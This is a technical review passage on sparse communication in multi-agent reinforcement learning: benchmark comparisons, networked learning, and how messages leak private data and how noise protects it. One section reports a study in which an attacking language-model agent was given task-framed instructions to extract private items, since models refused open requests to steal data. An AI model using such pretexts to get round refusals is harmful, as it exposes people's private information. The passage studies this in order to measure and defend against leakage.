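An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome for the team. If the coordinator's signals are useless, the robots do best to ignore them, and while they do, the coordinator gains nothing by sending better ones. Both policies are then stable, even though the team would do better if both changed.

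Sampling works well for decisions that depend on averages, such as how many robots to send to each district, but poorly for detecting rare events. If one robot in 100 finds a closed bridge, a coordinator that samples ten robots per step has only a 10% chance of sampling that robot in the first step, and a 65% chance within ten steps.

### When distant agents matter

Local communication works badly when agents share a resource. Suppose the city has one fast charger, and two robots set off for it from opposite ends. They may be 30 hops apart on the radio network, but each robot's choice affects whether the other has to queue. Qu and colleagues' model can represent this because its graph links agents that affect each other, whatever the distance between them. In their wireless example, two users are neighbours if they share an access point. But if all 100 robots use the same charger, they are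 all neighbours, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method then has the same exponential growth as central learning.

Ding and Pournaras describe a junction that clears its own queue quickly and so sends too many cars to the next one, which spreads the congestion. After an accident, a junction may need to accept longer queues so that the whole road can recover. With only local information, the agent can't easily tell whether its queue comes from its own timing, too many cars arriving or a blockage further on, so its learning algorithm may reinforce the wrong action. Information from the next junction isn't always enough, because the blockage may be several junctions away.

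Discounting does little to limit the influence of distant agents here, because decisions that depend on distant bottlenecks tend to be rewarded late. A delivery robot may find out only after five minutes, or 3,000 steps, whether it chose a good route. For that reward to keep 40% of its value, the discount factor must be about 0.9997. The decay bound at 20 hops is then 99% of its maximum. A discount factor high enough to value late rewards also gives distant agents time to affect the robot.

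Choosing neighbours by something other than physical distance can help. Jensen and Goppelsroeder suggest learning a measure of closeness that puts agents near each other when they matter to each other's decisions. Two robots heading for the same charger would then count as neighbours, but they would need a radio link across the city to exchange messages directly. A blocked bridge concerns every robot whose route crosses it, so a server could broadcast the closure once to the whole fleet without a learned measure, and the robots could keep their frequent position reports local.

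## What teams lose when agents hear less

How much a team loses when its agents hear less depends on how much the messages helped. If agents already do well on a task without communicating, almost any sparse scheme will match all-to-all communication. A comparison therefore needs a baseline in which agents send nothing while they act.

### Silent teams

For years, researchers tested cooperative methods mainly on StarCraft battles, where teams that did not communicate did very well. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained agents with independent PPO, in which each agent estimates only its own local value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy in small, limited steps. With little tuning, independent PPO matched or beat the leading methods that estimate a joint value for the team.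 MAPPO's agents also do not communicate in battle, and they won most of their games in the comparison by Shaik and colleagues.

The battles vary so little that a memorised sequence of moves can win, which explains part of this success. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that many of the original maps have solutions that ignore the agents' observations. A redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random. Its designers also wanted agents to see things that matter for their teammates' choices. According to *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), attempts to train teams on SMACv2 have confirmed that it is harder.

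Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including both generations of StarCraft maps. They trained teams with independent PPO and MAPPO, once with a network that has memory and once with one that uses only the current observation. Memory reliably improved the reward in only 43% of the scenarios. In the others, agents did as well without it. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had already found that many common benchmarks don't require reasoning over time.

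Memory is not a substitute for messages, so the audit doesn't prove that messages are useless in the other 57%.

Tessera and colleagues also estimate "private information flow", which is how much agent i's history helps to predict agent j's action when j's own history is already known. This measure can't show how much messages would help a team that doesn't communicate. If j chooses its action from its own history alone, i's history adds nothing to the prediction, so the exact value is zero in every task. Messages could still help if i's history would change j's best action. A direct test is to train a team in which every agent gets everyone's observations and compare it with a team that doesn't communicate.

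### Tasks that leave no room for messages

The performance of communication schemes can differ only within the gap between a team that doesn't communicate and a fully informed one. In the StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, Xu and colleagues' QMIX agents won 99.4% of games without communicating. A scheme that delivers exactly the right facts and one that delivers noise, which the agents learn to ignore, would both win about 99% of those games, so any ranking of the two would come from chance or differences in training.

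Teams that don't communicate can even outperform teams whose agents hear everyone. In the infrastructure maintenance tests by Li and colleagues, CommNet scored lower than QMIX, which uses no communication, in five of six tasks. On the offshore wind farm with 100 components, QMIX scored 65.6 and CommNet 34.7. The messages may have made learning harder, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

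In other tasks, communication has plenty of room to improve results. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a game in which each of two agents must walk to a landmark, but only the other agent knows which one. Agents that did not communicate did worst in this game and in the study's four other tasks.

A small change to the rewards can determine whether agents need to communicate. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) varies the penalty for failing to cooperate. Messages made little difference when the penalty was 0.50, but when it was 0.75, agents that didn't communicate couldn't solve the task.

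A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose two hunters each earn a reward of 1 if they attack together, and a hunter that attacks alone receives the penalty. If a hunter hears nothing from its partner and expects it to join with probability 0.4, the expected reward for attacking is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.10 with the smaller penalty and 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.05 with the larger one, so it should attack only when the penalty is smaller. A reliable message that the partner will join would make attacking worthwhile in both cases.

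### SCoUT against ExpoComm in Battle

Vora and colleagues ran the largest direct test of sparse schemes. They compared SCoUT, which learns whom to message, with ExpoComm, which uses a fixed ring pattern. In their game, Battle, two equal teams start in dense blocks on opposite sides of a grid. Each agent moves or attacks, and a kill takes at least five hits. After at most 200 steps, the team with more survivors wins.

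Vora and colleagues trained every method for 4 million steps at each team size and tested it on 20 evaluation seeds. The opponent was a pretrained team of independent Q-learners, agents that don't communicate and each learn a score for every action. The table gives the percentage of games won, with the average percentage of enemies eliminated in brackets.

| Method | 20 a side | 64 a side | 81 a side | 100 a side |
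|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100 (95) | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (99) |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 0 (11) | 95 (94) | 96 (72) | 96 (75) |
| ExpoComm, static | 0 (3) | 0 (1) | 60 (57) | 65 (36) |
| Independent Q-learners | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (7) | 0 (0) |
| CommFormer | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

With 64 or more agents a side, the win rates of SCoUT and one-peer ExpoComm differed by about one game in 20, too little to separate them, but SCoUT won much faster. With 100 agents a side, SCoUT eliminated three quarters of the enemy in every game, taking 39 steps on average. ExpoComm did so in only 60% of games and took 160 steps.

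ExpoComm's score at 20 a side is harder to accept as a measure of the method. Li and colleagues tested Battle with 20, 42 and 64 a side and found ExpoComm ahead across their benchmarks as a whole. A pattern that works for 64 agents should also work for 20, since news has fewer agents to reach. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- Space. Vora and colleagues put 64 agents a side on a 40 × 40 grid, while Li and colleagues used a 70 × 70 grid, with three times the area. In a crowded fight, useful partners are close by and change quickly, which suits learned recipients better than a fixed ring.
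- Training length. Li and colleagues trained for 5 million steps, a quarter longer. This alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0% at the smallest size.
- Tuning. Li and colleagues tried two learning rates for ExpoComm and the baselines. A learning rate that suits one map and team size can fail on another.
- Opponents. Both groups used pretrained independent Q-learners, but two such teams can differ in strength.

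CommFormer's runs with 81 and 100 agents per side stopped early, but that explains only part of its failure, because it also won no games with 20 or 64 per side.

The independent learners' results look like a training failure. Their opponents were trained with the same kind of algorithm, and two equally trained teams should each win about half the decided games. Instead, the learners eliminated almost nobody. The rewards may have discouraged them from fighting, since every attack carries a penalty of 0.1 and a hit earns only 0.2. An agent that attacks at random mostly misses, and may learn to stop attacking before it makes a kill, which earns 5.

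Vora and colleagues changed the learning algorithm as well as the communication. SCoUT learns with PPO, while ExpoComm, in its original Battle version, builds on Q-learning. The StarCraft results show how well agents can do with PPO without communicating, but the Battle test has no silent PPO team, so it can't separate the value of SCoUT's messages from the value of its learner. It also has no team in which every agent hears every other, so it ranks sparse schemes but doesn't measure what a team loses by communicating sparsely.

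### Central, networked and independent learners

Another group of experiments varies how agents share what they learn. Mean-field methods handle very large teams of identical agents by replacing individual teammates with a distribution, such as the share of the fleet in each district. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) compares three ways of training such a team. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (Benjamin, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, develops the work.

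In all three designs, 500 agents act on a 20 × 20 grid and every agent has its own neural network.

- Central: agent 1 learns from its own experience, and every other agent receives a copy of its updated network. The agents also get the true average reward and the true distribution of the team.
- Independent: agents learn separately and exchange nothing.
- Networked: agents within a set radius share rewards and position counts, then exchange policies.

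In the policy exchange, each networked agent tries out its updated policy for 20 steps, records its own discounted reward, and broadcasts its network with this score. It then keeps its own policy or adopts one it has received, choosing at random with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores divided by a temperature τ. A low τ strongly favours high scores. Suppose an agent is choosing among three policies with scores of 2, 3 and 5. With τ = 1, it adopts the best with probability 0.84 and the worst with probability 0.04, so the expected score is about 4.6. The central design copies agent 1's policy whatever its score, so the expected score is the plain average, 3.3. In the experiments τ rose from 0.001 to 1 during training, so at first agents almost always took the best policy available.

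### Why spreading the best policy helps

Benjamin proves that, under certain assumptions, the networked team's expected reward after each round of learning is at least as high as the central team's. In symbols,

E[W(π_net)] ≥ E[W(π_cent)],

where W(π) is the expected discounted reward when a whole, infinitely large population follows policy π. The proof covers coordination games, which reward agents for behaving alike, and anti-coordination games, which reward them for behaving differently. It goes as follows:

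1. After the updates, all 500 policies differ, so every agent gets the same benefit or penalty from similarity. A higher score must then mean a better policy.
2. The central design passes on an arbitrary policy, which is of average quality in expectation. The exchange favours policies with higher scores.
3. The proof assumes that the networked team ends up agreeing on one policy. Both teams are then equally uniform, and the better policy still earns more.

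The theorem also assumes that the 20-step scores rank the policies correctly, that the agents' estimates of the average reward and the distribution are accurate, and that a policy which is better for 500 agents is also better for an infinite population.

Selection also makes it easier to assign credit when agents share a reward, because scoring each policy by the agent's own reward tends to filter out useless actions that happened to coincide with teammates' success.

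The centralised design in this comparison is weak because it uses one agent's experience and never checks the result. A server could instead collect all 500 scores and send out the best policy. Under the theorem's assumptions, no networked team could do better than this, since neighbours can at best agree on the same policy.

Using the server would also take less traffic. Each network has about 180,000 weights, or 5.8 million bits, so one exchange takes 500 broadcasts and about 2.9 billion bits. The server would need 500 short scores, one upload and one broadcast, or about 12 million bits if every agent is within range. The theorem therefore supports choosing among many policies, which a team can do with or without a central server.

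### When a smaller radius does better

Benjamin tested six games, with five training runs for each setting and one round of communication per exchange. In the two coordination games, agents had to gather at one place. In the four anti-coordination games, they had to spread out over the grid, over four corner targets, around a central point or along a ring.

Networked teams beat independent learners in all six games at every communication radius, from 20% to 100% of the longest distance on the grid. They also beat the central team in all four anti-coordination games. In the coordination games, where a team needs to agree, networked teams with radii of 60% or less did worse than the central team.

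With the corner targets, the order reversed, and smaller radii tended to do better than larger ones. Before rescaling, an agent standing still on a target earns −ln(the share of the population there). Each agent therefore earns 0 if the whole team stands on one corner and 1.39 if the team splits evenly over four. Early in training, agents gain from copying anyone who has learned to stand still on a target. Later, copying makes them too similar, and too many go to the same corner. With smaller radii, separate groups keep different policies. Benjamin cautions that the differences between radii may not be significant.

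Networked teams also coped when every link failed 90% of the time, while the central team fell behind them even in the gathering game, where it had previously matched them. But these games don't test what agents lose by hearing fewer observations, because the best behaviour in them doesn't depend on where the others are at a given moment. When Benjamin replaced the information about the team's distribution with zeros, the networked teams did about as well as before, so the gains came from sharing policies during training.

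### A task where local information must fail

Tasks where the answer is certain help show what agents lose by missing observations. In one such task, 100 robots stand on a ring, and each independently receives a token with probability one half. Each robot must say whether the total number of tokens is odd, and the team's reward is the share of correct answers.

A robot that has heard from everyone except robot 57 still has to guess whether the total number of tokens is odd. Robot 57 holds a token with probability one half, whatever the others hold, so the total is odd with probability one half. Knowing whether each of the other 99 robots holds a token is therefore no better than knowing nothing. No training method, message format or choice of neighbours can raise the robot's score above 50% without information about robot 57.

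Robots need only a few communication links if they can relay information and have enough time. Each robot can repeatedly combine its own token with a one-bit tally from the robot behind it, which records whether the count so far is odd. After 99 steps, every robot knows whether the total is odd, but a robot that must answer sooner has to guess.

ExpoComm's one-peer pattern reaches all 100 robots in seven steps, but a simple odd-or-even tally would fail because some tokens arrive by two routes, and counting a token twice leaves the tally unchanged. With 64 robots, each token arrives once and the tally is correct after six steps.

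Few real tasks are this sensitive to missing information. If the robots only had to say whether more than half of them hold tokens, a robot that knew which of 25 robots held tokens would be right roughly two thirds of the time, and one that knew this for 50 robots would be right about three quarters of the time.

### A task where local information suffices

If each robot instead has to say whether the number of tokens held by itself and its two nearest neighbours is odd, one bit from each neighbour is enough for it to answer correctly, whatever the team's size. Without communication, it still scores 50%. In a team of 100, all-to-all communication would send each robot 97 more bits that are irrelevant to its answer, and a learning algorithm would have to learn to ignore them.

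The two tasks are opposite ends of a scale set by r, the number of places in each direction that count towards a robot's answer. With r = 0 no robot needs a message, with r = 1 messages from neighbours are enough, and with r = 50 the answer depends on the whole ring. A robot that hears from others up to k places away in each direction can always answer correctly if k is at least r, and otherwise must guess.

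### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Recent studies already contain parts of the right experiment. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, place each communication scheme between a silent team and a team with full observations, and count the information that agents receive. *MUTE* (2026) reports communication rates beside win rates and includes silent QMIX and MAPPO teams. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds every traffic-signal method it compares on the same learning algorithm. A decisive test would combine these features with tasks of known range:

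1. Train teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on tasks with several values of r, using both the odd-or-even question and the gentler majority question.
2. Give every scheme the same number of bits per agent per step, including relayed messages and packet headers, and report training traffic separately.
3. Use the same learning algorithm, the same number of training steps and the same number of tuning runs for every scheme, and repeat the training from several random starts.
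4. Include a silent team with the same critics and extra training signals, a team with all observations, and a hand-written solution. Odd-or-even rules are hard to learn by trial and error, so a trained team can fail even when it has every token.

The same number of bits allows different message sizes on different networks. If an agent can send 640 bits per step and must send a separate copy to each receiver, then in a team of 100 it can send about 6 bits to each teammate or 320 bits to each of two neighbours. On a shared radio channel, the local scheme loses most of this advantage in message size, so the experiment needs to cover both kinds of network.

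Scores are easier to compare as a share of the available gain:

(scheme − silent team) / (full observations − silent team).

By this measure, agents with continuous information-bottleneck messages achieved 70% of the available gain in Farooq and Iqbal's search task. The codebook agents achieved 117%, which is possible only because the fully informed team had not learned to use all its information. The experiment therefore also needs a hand-written solution for comparison.

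If local teams keep their full score as they grow from 100 to 1,000 agents on tasks where r is within their reach, missing distant messages does not hurt their performance on those tasks. If all-to-all teams score lower than local teams on the same tasks, the extra messages are making learning harder.

Nobody knows r in advance for a real fleet, but a company could estimate it in simulation. It could train a team with all observations, then train it again with only the observations of robots within five kilometres, then two, then one, and find the distance at which delivery performance starts to drop.

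## What messages reveal, and whether fewer links protect it

If a company found that its robots deliver just as well when they hear only teammates within two kilometres, it could cut its radio traffic. Its customers' data might also reach fewer machines, but how much that protects the data depends on who is trying to learn it and which data they want.

### Who might learn what

*DPMAC* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of autonomous cars, which can drive more safely and efficiently when they share information. Their owners may object because the messages could reveal their daily routines. A single position report reveals little, but a few weeks of reports show where the car is parked overnight and on weekday mornings, and which clinic it visits on Thursdays.

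Besides location over time, a team can expose:

- Observations, such as a camera image of a customer's front door.
- Rewards. If the agents have different owners, one agent's rewards may show how much its owner earns.
- Policy and critic parameters. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid and then followed the same path after the researchers removed the obstacles from its view. It had memorised the training map, so someone with a copy of the policy could learn about the map.

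Someone who wants these data could be in any of four positions:

| Observer | With all-to-all communication | With local communication |
|---|---|---|
| Curious teammate | Messages from all 99 others, or only their average if a hub computes it | Messages from neighbours, plus whatever they relay |
| Eavesdropper with a radio | Every unencrypted transmission within range | The same, though weaker transmissions reach fewer places |
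| Operator of a hub | Every message | Nothing, if there is no hub |
| Operator of central training | Every observation, action and reward used in training | The same, unless the agents also train locally |

A curious teammate follows the communication rules but tries to learn more than the task requires. In practice, this is either someone who has hacked a robot or a company that runs some of the robots in a shared fleet.

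### Rebuilding an observation from a message

A person cannot interpret a learned message of 64 numbers by reading it, but the message helps teammates only because it carries information about what the sender saw. Some methods deliberately strengthen the connection between messages and observations. The method in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* trains messages to help predict the agents' next observations. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make reconstructing the global state the main goal. A language model writes a program that turns observations into messages, then revises it so that every agent can reconstruct that state as accurately as possible.

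To check the program, Bae and colleagues train a decoder, a network that predicts the state from an agent's own history. They run it with and without the message, and count a number in the state as recovered if the squared error is below a threshold. Their agents use the reconstructed state to cooperate, but a curious teammate could build a similar decoder to spy on robot 12:

1. Collect pairs of observations and messages. In many methods all agents run the same network, so one stolen robot can produce the message for any observation that the attacker feeds it.
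2. Train a decoder on these pairs to predict the observation from the message.
3. Apply the decoder to the messages that robot 12 sends.

The decoder's accuracy alone doesn't show how much the messages leak. If 95% of customers are at home when a parcel arrives, a decoder that always answers "at home" is right 95% of the time without reading anything. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, therefore compare the decoder with the best guess that someone could make without the messages. For a private input s and observed messages M, the leakage is

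E[−log p(s)] − E[−log p(s | M)].

The first term is the average loss from guessing, and the second is the decoder's average loss. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss from guessing in the parcel example is 0.29 bits per customer. A decoder that is always certain and always right has a loss of zero, so the leakage is 0.29 bits, the maximum possible. A decoder that assigns 95% to "at home" whatever the message contains has the same loss as guessing, so the leakage is zero.

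Because this measure is an average, it can miss rare facts such as the flag for urgent medicine. It also assumes a strong decoder, so a failed attack may mean either that the messages are safe or that the attacker needs a better network.

### What a decoder recovered from shared memory

Asif and colleagues tested teams of language models that pass each other their key-value caches, the internal vectors a model stores for the text it has read. Like learned messages in reinforcement learning, these vectors are unreadable to people. The table gives results for four copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, working in sequence on a privacy benchmark. Helpfulness measures how useful the team's work is, from 0 to 1.

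| Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 0.780 |
| Training agents to respect privacy in what they write and do | 84.5% | 0.612 |
| LCGuard, trained on each link separately | 25.9% | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, trained on all links together | 21.6% | 0.710 |

Checking an agent's visible behaviour isn't enough, as the second row shows. The training in that row cut the leak rate, a separate measure, from 58% to 18%, but a decoder that read the vectors succeeded almost as often as before.

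LCGuard transforms each cache before the agent sends it. Training alternates between teaching a decoder to rebuild the private inputs and teaching the transformation to prevent this. The transformation minimises the task loss minus β times the decoder's loss, so a larger β favours privacy. In a separate test, raising β from 0 to 2 cut the attack success rate from 81% to 19.5% but also lowered helpfulness from 0.800 to 0.535.

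Protecting all links together worked better because an attacker can combine several messages that each reveal little. Checking a fleet's messages one at a time could therefore underestimate what a hub or a group of hacked robots can learn.

With β fixed at 0.25, attack success rose from 28.5% with a small decoder network to 36.5% with a larger one. Both rates exceed the 21.6% in the table, although the model, benchmark and number of agents were the same, so the degree of protection depends on other parts of the set-up. A low success rate in a company's own tests doesn't show that a better-equipped attacker would fail.

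### Averages can give individual values away

Even when agents average their messages, as in CommNet, two averages can be enough to recover an individual message. Suppose five robots each hold a private number and an observer learns that the average is 6, so the total is 30. One robot leaves, and the average of the remaining four is 5, so their total is 20. The departed robot's number was therefore 10.

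This calculation assumes that the other numbers stay the same. If each of the remaining four rose by 0.5 in the meantime, the new average would be 5.5 and the observer would calculate 8 instead of 10. In a large team whose messages change ten times a second, these errors would often hide a single robot's contribution. The method works better on facts that change slowly, such as a robot's home depot.

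Sparse graphs can leak a message in the same way even if no robot leaves. Suppose robot X receives the average of messages from A, B and D, which is 6, and robot Y receives the average from A and B, which is 5. If X and Y share their averages, they can subtract Y's total of 10 from X's total of 18 and learn that D sent 8. If a hub had instead given both robots the average of the whole team, they would learn nothing by sharing because they would hold the same number.

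*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that such attacks can work even when the colluding participants don't know whose values went into each average or how they were weighted. It studies decentralised learning, in which participants train a shared model on private data and average their models with their neighbours'. The participants used secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined result, but the attackers still recovered other participants' individual updates, from which they could reconstruct training data. The experiments used images, tables and text, so they bear most directly on agents that exchange parameters while learning.

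### Does local communication protect privacy?

The best argument for local communication is that fewer parties receive raw data. Under all-to-all exchange with separate messages, an attacker who hacks one of 100 robots can read messages from the other 99. If each robot receives messages from only two neighbours and no robot relays anything, the attacker can read messages from only those two. Local communication also has no hub whose operator could read everything.

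This advantage shrinks as the robots move, since a robot with two neighbours at a time may come within range of dozens during a shift. Physical neighbours can also be the people an owner most wants to hide something from. Two cars that park on the same street exchange messages there every night, so the messages reveal when one of them doesn't come home.

Neighbours also learn more about each other than they would through a hub that shares only averages. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) compared decentralised learning, in which participants see each neighbour's individual update, with federated learning, in which they see only a server's average of everyone's updates. In tests on image data, participants in the decentralised system could tell more accurately whether a particular image was in someone else's training set.

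Whether local communication is safer therefore depends on whom the owner distrusts. It removes a hub operator who could read everything, but it lets a curious neighbour see individual messages, when a hub could have sent that neighbour only an average.

Pasquini and colleagues also found that adding links has opposite effects on two kinds of leak. In a sparse network, each participant's model depends mostly on its own and its neighbours' data, so a neighbour's model reveals a lot about that neighbour. In a chain of five, for example, the update from one end reaches the other with a weight of 1/54. In networks of 36 participants, increasing the number of neighbours from 3 to 24 made each update less revealing. But a participant with more links also sees more updates and can combine them to isolate another participant's contribution. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to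 Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) also reports that models are more vulnerable when the network mixes them poorly. The research is divided, and Yu and colleagues cite work that finds a privacy advantage in peer-to-peer learning.

### Relays carry data past the neighbours

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that a participant can recover data from others with whom it never communicates. Its simplest case is gossip averaging, in which participants repeatedly average their values with their neighbours', as they also do in consensus learning. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line and hold the values 9, 3 and 6. A receives messages only from B.

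1. B sends its number, 3.
2. B then averages the three numbers and gets (9 + 3 + 6)/3 = 6.
3. B sends the 6. A multiplies it by three, subtracts its own 9 and B's 3, and gets 6, which is C's number.

In a larger network, every message gives the attacker another linear equation in the private values. The attacker needs to know the graph and the averaging weights, which let it work out in advance which participants it will be able to expose. A designer can do the same to audit the network.

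El Mrini and colleagues then tested an attack on decentralised learning itself. They put the attacker at one end of a line of 31 participants, each with one private image. With a simple model, the attacker produced informative reconstructions of images up to 28 hops away. With a small convolutional network, a common type of image model, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 hops away.

These results favour the attacker, because the attack works best when updates change slowly, for instance near the end of training. A delivery robot's observations, by contrast, change at every step. A robot at the end of a line receives one message per step while 99 others produce new observations, so it generally can't solve for all of them. But methods that relay several times within a step give the attacker more equations about the same observations. El Mrini and colleagues note that repeated averaging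 between updates makes their attack easier. DG-MAPPO also relays repeatedly, but its attention weights vary with the data, so the equations aren't simple and an attacker would probably need a trained decoder.

El Mrini and colleagues found that a single attacker exposed more participants in better-connected networks, and that the attacker's number of neighbours was the best predictor of its success. This supports using fewer links. Pasquini and colleagues' results favour more links because their study measures how much each update reveals, whereas El Mrini and colleagues count how many participants an attacker can reach.

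### Sending parameters instead of rewards

In Zhang and colleagues' consensus method, agents share their critics' parameters but not their rewards. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020) warn in *More Than Privacy* that keeping data on the device is not a strong enough privacy guarantee, because parameter updates can leak that data.

For example, suppose the critic is a single number that estimates the average reward, and each new reward moves the number a tenth of the way towards that reward. If a neighbour knows the number was 4 and then receives the updated value, 4.6, it can work out that the reward was 10, because 0.6 is a tenth of the gap between 4 and 10.

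A real critic has many parameters, and its update also depends on the state and the actions. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a neighbour already knows the state and actions, but to infer the reward it also needs the critic's parameters from just before the update. Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations where a neighbour can work out the equivalent for a shared model: at the first step, if everyone starts with the same parameters; once all the models have converged; and at any time, if the attacker has links to all of the victim's other neighbours. A dense cluster of robots would often meet the last condition. Consensus learning therefore hides rewards from casual inspection but sets no formal limit on what a neighbour can infer.

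### A measurement on language-model teams

The closest measurement of how the communication graph affects leakage comes from *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested teams of four to six language-model agents. The agents exchanged text and had not been trained by reinforcement learning to work as a team. One agent, the target, received a synthetic private document, such as an adoption certificate. All the agents then discussed a harmless question about that kind of document for up to ten rounds. The attacking agent's instructions described its requests for information as necessary for the task, because the models often refused when told openly to steal data. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the 104 private items they could find in the attacker's final message or infer from it.

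With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the items in a complete graph, where every agent receives messages from every other agent, and 13.0% in a chain. The table splits the chain's result by distance, and its last column averages the published results for every pair of positions at that distance.

| Hops from target to attacker | Chain, target at one end | Chain, all positions |
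|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

An attacker next to the target in the chain recovered 25.0% on average, almost the same as in the complete graph, so having fewer links did not protect the target from its direct neighbours. The chain protected the target better overall because most attackers were further away.

In a star network, where all messages pass through one hub agent, attackers recovered more when either they or their target was the hub. An attacker at the hub recovered 26.0% of an outer agent's items, and an outer attacker recovered 30.8% of the hub's. An outer attacker recovered 12.8% of another outer agent's items.

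The effect of the graph was much less clear with other models. For GPT-4o, every leakage rate was between about 1% and 5%, and the ranking of the graphs changed with the number of agents. With six agents, leakage was 4.5% in the complete graph and 2.2% in the chain, but the complete graph's standard deviation was 2.2 points. Even with Llama, three equivalent placements in the complete graph gave 22.4%, 26.0% and 27.6%, so differences of a few points mean little.

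The finding about direct neighbours should carry over to trained teams, since a neighbour receives the sender's own message however few other links there are. Times and locations leaked most, and delivery robots' messages are full of both. Official identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. A network that sends 64 learned numbers has no such training to keep it from passing on a customer's address.

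The protection from distance is less likely to carry over to trained teams. A language model relaying a conversation leaves out details that seem irrelevant to the question, including the private items. El Mrini and colleagues' networks relayed exact averages, which an attacker could undo across 28 hops. A trained team could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on what its training rewards. ExpoComm trains each agent's message to describe the whole team's situation, so a robot across the city could learn much the same from it as a nearby robot.

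## Protecting messages with noise and encryption

Cutting links limits who receives a message, but recipients can still learn from its contents. Agents can add random noise to their messages to obscure private facts, or they can encrypt their numbers and compute with the encrypted values.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. Take a randomised procedure f that turns a set of private records into an output, such as a message. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

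Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. If δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds about that record by at most e^ε. The δ term allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny.

One parcel in a thousand carries the flag for urgent medicine, so before any message arrives, an observer puts the probability for a given parcel at 0.1%. At ε = 1, no output can raise that probability above about 0.27%, but at ε = 10, an output could raise it to 96%. According to Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, researchers typically choose ε between 0.01 and 10, so a method can satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still protect very little.

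The bound holds whatever the observer already knows and however they analyse the output, and no test with a decoder can establish this. But the guarantee weakens with each output. Zhu and colleagues explain in their survey of differential privacy that the budgets of successive outputs add up, so m outputs at ε each give a total of mε. A robot that sends ten messages a second at ε = 1 reaches a total of 36,000 in an hour, which is too large for this bound to give any meaningful protection.

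### Hiding a bit with coin flips

Zhao and colleagues introduce their method, DPMAC, with a simple game. Each of N agents holds a private bit, 0 or 1, and has to estimate how many agents hold a 1. To protect its bit, an agent replaces it with a fair coin flip with probability

p = 2/(e^ε + 1),

and otherwise sends the true bit. Statisticians call this randomised response. At ε = 1, p is about 0.54, and the bit that arrives is correct 73% of the time. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.95 and the bit is correct only 52.5% of the time. Either way, an agent is e^ε times as likely to send its true bit as the opposite one, exactly the ratio that the definition allows.

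Receivers who know p can correct for the coin flips. Suppose 60 of the other 100 agents hold a 1. At ε = 1, a receiver gets about 54.6 ones on average. It subtracts the 26.9 ones it expects from coin flips, divides by 1 − p = 0.46, gets 60 and adds its own bit. This works on average, but dividing by a small number also magnifies the random scatter. The standard error of the corrected sum is

√(N − 1) · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

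| Other agents | Standard error, ε = 1 | As a share of the others | Standard error, ε = 0.1 | As a share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 48% | 20 | 500% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 9.6% | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 960 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |

With 101 agents at ε = 0.1, the typical error is about as large as the largest possible sum. Even at ε = 1 the estimate is poor. If the true bits are fair coin flips, an agent that ignores every message and guesses that 50 of the others hold a 1 is typically off by only 5. The game's reward doesn't penalise large errors in individual guesses, because it compares the true sum with the average guess, so an unbiased guess scores perfectly however much it varies.

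The relative error shrinks as the team grows because the errors of different agents partly cancel out, so a very large fleet could use randomised response to count robots with low batteries. The method works badly for a question about one robot. If robot 12 asks whether robot 40 is on the footbridge, the answer at ε = 1 is wrong 27% of the time. A majority vote over eleven freshly randomised answers would be right about 95% of the time, but robot 40 would then have used a total privacy budget of 11.

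Noise does the most harm in tasks that depend on every piece of information. In the odd-or-even game with 100 robots, each robot would do essentially no better than a coin flip if the bits were made noisy at ε = 1. In the local version, where only the two nearest neighbours' bits matter, each robot would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% without messages and 100% with exact ones.

### DPMAC's sender, receiver and noise

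DPMAC (2023) applies the same two ideas to learned messages. Each agent adds noise to its messages before sending them, and receivers learn to account for the noise. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the first framework for private communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

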